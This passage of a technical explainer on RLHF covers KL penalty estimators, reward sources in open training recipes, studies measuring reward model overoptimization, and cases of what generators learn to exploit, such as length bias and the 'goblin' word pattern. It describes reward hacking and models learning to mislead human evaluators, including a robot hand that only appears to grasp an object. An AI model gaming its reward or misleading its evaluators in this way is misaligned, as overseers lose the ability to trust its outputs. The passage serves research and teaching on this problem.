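DeepSeek also took the KL penalty out of the reward. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the KL divergence directly to the loss. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token, so the total penalty can grow with the length of the response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues in an appendix that this may discourage long responses, which would handicap a model meant to reason at length before it answers.

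### Why the KL estimate matters

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found that moving the penalty from the reward to the loss can determine whether training works.

Developers usually estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses in one of two ways, which researchers call K1 and K3. For each token,

$$\text{K1} = \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \text{K3} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

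For the earlier prompt with two possible responses, the reference model gives each response half the time, while the trained generator gives the first one 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.37 nats. For the first and second responses respectively, K1 is 0.59 and −1.61, and K3 is 0.14 and 2.39. Both estimators average 0.37 over the generator's own samples. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

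The optimizer uses the slope of the divergence, meaning how the divergence would change if the generator changed, rather than its size. A change to the generator alters both the estimate for each response and how often each response comes up. A penalty in the loss captures only the first effect, and a penalty in the reward captures only the second. For K1, the first effect averages out to zero, so K1 in the reward gives the correct slope, while K1 in the loss contributes only noise to it.

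In the two-response example, using K3 in the reward is worse than using no penalty, because it moves the generator further from the reference model. K3 penalizes the common response by 0.14 and the rare one by 2.39, so the generator learns to give the common response even more often. K1 penalizes the common response by 0.59 and gives the rare one a bonus of 1.61, which pushes the generator back towards an even split.

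| Estimator and its place | Average pull in the two-response example | Training results of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Towards the reference model, at the correct strength | Stable, with the best accuracy |
| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Away from the reference model | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Towards the reference model, at about twice the correct strength | Stable, with lower accuracy |

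The training runs used mathematics problems and two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at four values of $\beta$. GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. This works tolerably because, token by token, it reduces the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which also keeps the generator near the reference model. At $\beta = 0.05$, switching to K1 in the reward raised Qwen's accuracy by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training material. Llama gained 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. The advantage seems real for these models, but it isn't clear where to expect it. All these runs used an automatic check of the answer as the reward, so the study did not test whether the four options would rank the same with a learned reward model, where the penalty matters more.

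DeepSeek's engineers found a related problem. When the generator gives a token a much lower probability than the reference model does, the gradient of K3 in the loss becomes very large, and noisy updates accumulate. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they multiplied K3 by the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which restores the missing part of each token's gradient, and reported more stable training.

### What open recipes use in 2025 and 2026

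The best evidence on current practice comes from the reports of developers who release their models' weights, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their main models. In these reports, the largest change since InstructGPT is the source of the reward. For mathematics and programming, a program that checks the answer or runs unit tests has largely replaced the learned reward model.

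The Allen Institute helped establish the approach with *Tulu 3* (2024), which applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after DPO. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning, using rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project as a case study, quotes the team as saying they did not use a neural reward model because they had found that it could suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training.

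The table summarizes four reports. StepFun's algorithm is related to PPO and still has a value model, while DeepSeek and the Allen Institute use GRPO or a variant of it.

| Report | Reward where a check exists | Reward for open-ended tasks | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Rules, plus terms for length and consistent language | Generative reward model with written criteria for each prompt | Varies by domain; weak or absent for mathematics |
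| *Olmo 3* | Automatic verifiers | Judging language model | None |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Rules, plus model-based verifiers for science | Generative reward model trained on preference pairs | 0.001 in the final stage |
| *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) | Rules and test cases | The generator itself acts as judge, with written criteria | Settings close to earlier DeepSeek models |

The three developers use language models that can reason about a response before judging it, and none describes using a conventional reward model, which reads a response and outputs one number. StepFun's judge still has much in common with a conventional reward model, because StepFun trained it on preference pairs with much the same loss. The judge compares each response with a fixed reference answer, and StepFun converts its confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate, which serves as the reward. StepFun found that it had to penalize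 length, and it gives zero reward to responses with invented citations or overconfident claims.

DeepSeek-V4 also changes what happens after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trains one final model to match the output distributions of more than ten of them. This last stage minimizes a weighted sum of KL divergences from the specialists. A flaw in a reward can still affect the final model, but only through a specialist that has learned to exploit it.

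Preference training without a reward model is also still used, though not always with human preferences. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the preferred answer in each DPO pair came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, because the developers assumed the larger model's answer was better. The order of the stages also varies. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, according to *Represented but misread* (2026).

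Olmo 3's published scores give some idea of what each stage contributes. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, reinforcement learning raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, from 75.9 to 88.2. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general requests, DPO raised the score from 43.9 to 50.6, and reinforcement learning then added only 1.5 points.

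A controlled comparison in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) suggests why developers still want a judged or learned reward for open-ended work. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained with either a verifier or a reward model, and results on mathematics and science were similar. On Arena-Hard, which tests answers to difficult user requests, the model scored 26.0 before this training, 27.2 after training with a verifier on mathematics problems, 31.4 with a reward model on the same problems, and 45.9 with a reward model on chat prompts. However, a language model judges the Arena-Hard answers, so part of the gain could reflect preferences that the judge and the reward model share.

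Developers do not agree on whether to use a KL penalty. The Allen Institute used GRPO with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$ for the 32-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), then dropped the penalty for Olmo 3 later the same year. Among smaller research projects in 2026, the training run in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* used a coefficient of 0.1, and the one in *DeepTool* used 0. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Other settings can also limit the divergence. In Tulu 3's 70-billion-parameter run, the KL divergence stayed well below 1, which the team attributed to a low learning rate.

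Dropping the penalty makes the most sense when a program can verify the answer, because a correct proof is still correct even if the reference model would never write anything like it. The case is weaker for a learned reward, because its errors are one of the main reasons for having the penalty. The Olmo team still trained without the penalty on general chat, where a judging model supplies the reward, so nothing in the objective limits the generator's total drift from the reference model.

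## Measuring overoptimization, 2022 to 2026

Stiennon and colleagues needed a trained generator and a round of paid labeling for every point on their curve of summary quality, and fitting a formula to such a curve takes many points. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the paid labeling by using a large reward model in place of the labelers.

### A reward model in place of people

Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT. It scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the team marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, held out 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They excluded two even smaller proxies because these did little better than chance.

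The researchers then optimized a generator against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the outputs with the gold model throughout. Most experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter generator that had gone through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers shifted the scores so that this generator averaged zero before optimization, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

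One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top response was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model makes mistakes too, since it scored the pothole answer above the correct one, "A sponge". Results for a single question are noisy, and the trends appear only in averages over many prompts.

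The experiment therefore measures how the scores of two reward models diverge under optimization. It misses errors that both models share with human labelers, such as approving a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that the results might not transfer to real labels, because reward models' errors tend to be similar.

### Two formulas for the gold score

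Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized generator and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score closely follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

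For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at the peak.) For PPO, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta$ times that distance.

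Suppose, with invented constants, that best-of-n has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. Its gold score peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws per prompt. Responses there average one standard deviation better than at the start. By 9 nats, or about 22,000 draws, the gain has shrunk to 0.75 standard deviations. Now suppose PPO has $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$. At 9 nats its gain is 1.14 and still rising. It peaks at 1.48 when $d = e^2$, or about 55 nats, and falls to 1.21 by 150 nats.

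Under the best-of-n formula, the entire gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, whatever the constants. For PPO the factor is $e^2$, about 7.4. A small overshoot loses little of the gain, since both curves are flat at the peak.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, but the alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose roughly in proportion to $d$. A developer needs some gold scores to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

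### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. For PPO, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, and $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxies grew. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. These trends let the team predict the peak for a given proxy size, but the PPO peak is sensitive to small errors in $\beta$. In the invented example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400 and doubles its height.

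More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below it, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. The proxies evidently needed new comparisons, since repeating the old ones barely helped. Above the threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. The threshold hardly depended on the proxy's size, though Gao and colleagues said that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings. They found no clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the amount of data.

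The generator's size had little effect on overoptimization when the team compared a 6-billion-parameter generator with the usual 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger model started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This suggests that a more capable generator won't necessarily exploit a reward model sooner, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both far smaller than current models.

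As in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. It also needed more to overoptimize. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold scores against proxy scores. PPO initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

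Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against a proxy of the same size with several KL penalty strengths. Surprisingly, the penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower divergence, much like stopping the run early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

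This result may look like stronger evidence against the penalty than it is. The team warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's clipping also slows the generator's drift, and for reasons they could not explain, this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Even if the result holds generally, the penalty can still be useful for stopping the generator at the right divergence, though it doesn't make the generator any better at that divergence.

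### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Gao and colleagues also used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit of Ziegler and colleagues' plan to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons between rounds of training. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, the distances add up, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, then the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

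Splitting the run into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. With the invented PPO constants and $d = e^2$, four rounds would add about 2.05 to the original 1.48. Each further round adds less because the gain grows with the logarithm of $k$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the generator had 410 million. After the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

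The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round and restarting the generator from its supervised version each time. Continuing from the latest generator was riskier because a generator that had badly overoptimized in an early round often failed to recover. The shrinking gains resemble what Gao and colleagues predicted, but the experiment doesn't test their formula directly, because distances don't add up across rounds when the generator is restarted, and pooling the comparisons makes each reward model better than the last.

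### Why the gold score falls

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues used this scheme to interpret their curves.

Regressional Goodhart is the case in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise, so the proxy tends to overrate its top-scoring responses. Suppose the gold reward $X$ and the noise $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, and measure both from their averages. Then

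$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts $X$ from the total. This slope is the covariance of $X$ and the total, which equals $\operatorname{Var}(X)$, divided by the variance of the total. If signal and noise have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better.

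This kind of error cannot make the gold score fall. The fraction is always positive (unless every response is equally good), so a higher proxy score still means a better response on average. Even if the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, a tenth of the apparent gain is real. Since the gold scores did fall, there must be another cause.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which the relation between proxy and gold scores changes at scores that were rare in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the responses that labelers compared, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. Optimization then lengthens answers past the point where more length improves them. On this reading, $\alpha$ reflects the regressional loss and $\beta$ the extremal loss, and $\beta$ falls with proxy size because larger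 reward models score unfamiliar responses more accurately. This explanation fits the curves, but the team did not test it separately.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In these experiments, the effect of causal Goodhart would look much like that of regressional Goodhart. Adversarial Goodhart requires a generator that deliberately manipulates the proxy. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the formulas might break down for models capable of it.

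Gao and colleagues' regressional formula assumes that the error is unrelated to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If quality has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$, their covariance is $c$ and both are normal, the average quality of top-scoring responses grows in proportion to the score, with slope

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

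When $c = 0$, this is the earlier fraction. The slope is always positive when quality varies more than the error does. When the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with quality, the slope can be negative, but then quality falls from the start. Jointly normal variables always give a straight line, so they cannot produce the rise followed by a fall seen in the experiments.

### Heavy-tailed errors

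Whether a KL penalty can limit overoptimization depends partly on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. They proved that if a reward is heavy-tailed, some generator achieves an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model.

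Suppose the chance that a response from the reference model scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that scores above 10,000 occur once in a trillion responses. If a generator gives such a response once in 1,000 times and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model, its average reward rises by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about $0.001 \times \log(10^{-3}/10^{-12})$, or 0.02 nats. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the KL divergence for the same change would be about 10 nats.

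If true quality does not have a heavy tail, the extreme scores come almost entirely from errors. The generator's average reward can then be very large even though its responses are no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty does not prevent it, because the generator's KL divergence from the reference model is tiny. But the proof shows only that such a generator exists. Training would still have to produce it, and a response that occurs once in a trillion samples is unlikely to be sampled.

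If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, the average quality of the best generator under the penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit.

The researchers used two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion, to score tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Tests of two reward models and a limited search cannot rule out heavy tails elsewhere, but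 they give no reason to think that heavy tails caused the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Kwa and colleagues instead suspect that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the proxy makes errors only on responses within 1 point of average. These errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An extremely high score is then much more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent one. They say that the average quality of the selected responses approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. The limit should be 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest errors to reach a given high score. In either case, further selection stops helping.

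The outcome can be even worse when errors depend on quality. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the lowest-quality responses tend to receive the largest errors, and the errors have a heavy tail. Selecting for high scores then drives average quality down to its minimum. The example is artificial, but a reward model that overrates long, confident nonsense would have the same kind of flaw. Errors concentrated in bad responses seem the most plausible of the proposed explanations, and they are hard to distinguish from what Gao and colleagues call extremal Goodhart.

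### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs with direct preference optimization (DPO), even though DPO trains the generator on stored comparisons. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with the reference summaries.

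With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, the models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model drifted furthest and got worse almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. In DPO the same network serves as generator and implicit reward model, so a larger generator also means a larger reward model. This may explain why size mattered here, although Gao and colleagues found that generator size hardly matters.

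The PPO formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The experiment therefore supports the general shape of the curve but gives little basis for choosing between the two formulas.

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the stored comparisons, so it leaves undetermined how likely the generator is to produce any of the countless others. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where one labeler prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. The loss is lowest when the generator makes these two equally likely relative to the reference model. The generator can achieve this by splitting all its probability evenly between them or by giving nearly all of it to the third response, which nobody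 has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

### Does the gold score always fall?

Two studies from October 2026 reach different results with recent open models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, as measured by two reward models from different families. The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. Regressional Goodhart alone could produce a shortfall of that size, but in the simple normal model the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy.

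*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a reward from a judging model that writes out its reasoning before it decides. The generator and judge each had 4 billion parameters. Between training steps 320 and 460, the generator's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. According to the paper, this shows that two automatic judges diverged, but does not establish that people would find the later responses worse.

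A plateau in the gold score could be the early stage of a fall, since Gao and colleagues' curves are nearly flat around the peak. Differences between reward models could also explain why some runs plateau and others fall. It therefore isn't safe to assume that every run will eventually collapse, or that a level gold score will stay level if training continues.

### How much optimization the comparisons can support

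A developer who has collected a certain number of comparisons would like to know how far to optimize against them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget in nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Either the number of comparisons or the KL budget limits the gain, whichever is smaller, so increasing only the larger one is useless.

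The proof treats the problem as picking a good response from a large pool. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the responses are relevant to a given prompt. The starting generator picks among the relevant responses without regard to reward.

If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, raising its mean by $m$ requires a KL divergence of at least $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, so a KL budget of $K$ nats limits the increase in average reward to at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

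The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and contain no information about any others. So the developer can do no better than find the best of about $2pM$ random draws. The highest of $N$ normal draws averages about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ for large $N$, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$.

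To show that a gain of this order is possible, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which gives the complete ranking with no more than $M$ comparisons. The generator then draws about $e^K$ relevant responses from this set, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked one. Since the logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half the logarithm of $M$, the result falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$ when both $M$ and $K$ are large. The same law holds with noisy labels, because each response's share of wins still gives a good ranking with enough comparisons.

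The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with $\log(pM)$. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, this is 12.6 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$) and 8.0 nats if 1% are ($p = 0.01$). But $p$ is a stylized quantity that nobody knows how to measure, so the advice describes how the budget should grow without giving its exact size.

In this theory, exceeding the budget wastes effort but does no harm. The proof uses the best estimate of each reward that the comparisons allow, which is right on average even for the top-scoring response. A real reward model is not guaranteed to be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies a similar selection problem and concludes, by contrast, that a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. With tight enough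 constraints, the same limited information can still lead to an improvement.

To test their law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons, which cover two prompts, to 300,000. They then used each proxy to select among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold reward that any amount of selection achieved, and fitted straight lines to it as a function of $\sqrt{\log M}$ and of three alternatives.

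The table gives the share of variance ($R^2$) that each function explains in four of the ten settings. "Reweighting" means giving each response a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score, which imitates the optimum of training with a KL penalty.

| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
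| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons, $M$, or even its square root. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. The measured gain may rise by a different percentage because the fitted line has an intercept. If this holds for human labels, collecting more of the same comparisons is an expensive way to improve a generator.

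The case for the square root is weaker. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit about equally well, and with noisy labels $\log M$ does slightly better. The two functions are hard to tell apart over this range because, once rescaled to agree at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. With exact labels, the square root fits the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin, but each fit uses only ten reward models.

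The team also increased the amount of data only by adding prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether the variety of prompts or the number of comparisons mattered more. The gold rewards for the four prompts the team examined were noticeably skewed, unlike the normal distribution in the proof. The law fitted well anyway, which may count in its favor.

No people labeled any of the comparisons, and the team did not train a generator against the proxies. Best-of-n and reweighting choose among responses the starting model already produced, while reinforcement learning can move a generator towards responses the starting model would almost never give. Best-of-n with 8,192 draws reaches a KL divergence of only about 8 nats, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A KL budget calculated from selection experiments would therefore probably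 be too small for a PPO run.

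## What language models learn to exploit, 2022 to 2026

Curves of proxy and gold scores show how much a generator gains or loses from training, but not how it raised its proxy score. Researchers have traced several of the methods language models use back through the reward model to the preference data. Some methods exploit the reward model's mistakes about what people prefer, and others exploit people's own mistakes.

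### Model error and human error

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in effect split the gold reward in two. The oracle reward $R^*$ is what the developers really want, such as a correct answer, and the human reward $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward $R^{\text{train}}$ is the proxy. If all three use the same scale, the error in the training reward has two parts:

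$$R^{\text{train}} - R^* = \big(R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}\big) + \big(R^{\text{human}} - R^*\big)$$

The first part is model error and the second is human error. More comparisons or a larger reward model can reduce model error but not human error, because a perfect copy of people's judgments would contain the same mistakes. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object exploited human error. The small reward model that scored summaries higher when they ended in "What should I do?" probably made a model error, since a larger one trained on similar data usually did the opposite.

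The two kinds of error also need different tests. Model error shows up when people judge the trained generator's outputs, because they will reject responses the reward model overrates. Finding human error requires a better standard than the labelers' judgment, such as a known answer or an expert with plenty of time.

### Length

Reinforcement learning against a reward model often makes responses longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the gain in reward comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair, with instructions to make one worse, and no human compared them.

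| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over supervised model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over supervised model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

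For the fourth row, the team grouped responses by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the average reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all the reward gain came from longer responses. Stack may look better partly because its supervised model already wrote answers close to the length limit.

A longer answer can also contain more information, and this method counts all of that gain as an effect of length. The team therefore ran PPO again with a reward that depends only on length, $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, which is highest when a response has the target length $L$. The last two rows show that this reward worked about as well as a learned reward model.

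The judges were OpenAI models imitating human annotators, and they may have favored long responses, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole result. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight responses from the supervised model and kept the longest, these won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although they were longer than the responses from length-only training. They suspect that the KL penalty made the difference, because a generator pushed to write more while staying close to ordinary text tends to add detail instead of repeating itself. Without the penalty, the length-only win rates fell to 53% and 51%. The outputs may therefore really have improved, but the learned reward models added little beyond what a formula for length achieved.

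In the first two rows of the table, a slight bias in the preference data becomes a strong one in the reward model. Suppose a reward model can learn nothing from the WebGPT comparisons except that longer responses win 55.7% of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit scores the longer response higher by $\log(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23 points. This is a weak preference, but nothing else affects the score, so best-of-n sampling would always choose the longest response.

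The real WebGPT reward model was close to this case. It predicted 61.5% of people's choices correctly, only about 6 percentage points better than always choosing the longer response. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the model's confidence in each training pair and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. Where the model was confident, it usually favored the longer response, even when people had chosen the shorter one. People chose the shorter response 44% of the time, so this preference for longer responses is mostly model error.

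The comparisons sometimes contain information that the reward model doesn't learn. When the team removed Stack pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, the reward model still predicted 61.9% of choices. A generator trained against it wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and beat the standard PPO model 57% of the time. After the same balancing, the WebGPT reward model was barely better than chance.

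The percentages come from small models and public datasets from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The problem persists without a conventional reward model. In 2026, StepFun still had to penalize length when its reward came from a judge model that generates reasoning before its verdict.

### Goblins

A reward can also favor particular words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors. The pattern became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

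OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same problem that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI did not explain how it had built this reward, so the step from preferences to reward is unknown.

The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of creatures became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt. OpenAI also reused some of the generator's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the pattern. It later found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by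 then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress such mentions.

It is hard to say whether this was model error or human error. OpenAI called a single goblin harmless and even charming, so a person comparing two responses might reasonably choose the one with the goblin. The problem is visible only when the same joke appears in thousands of conversations.

### Sycophancy in the preference data

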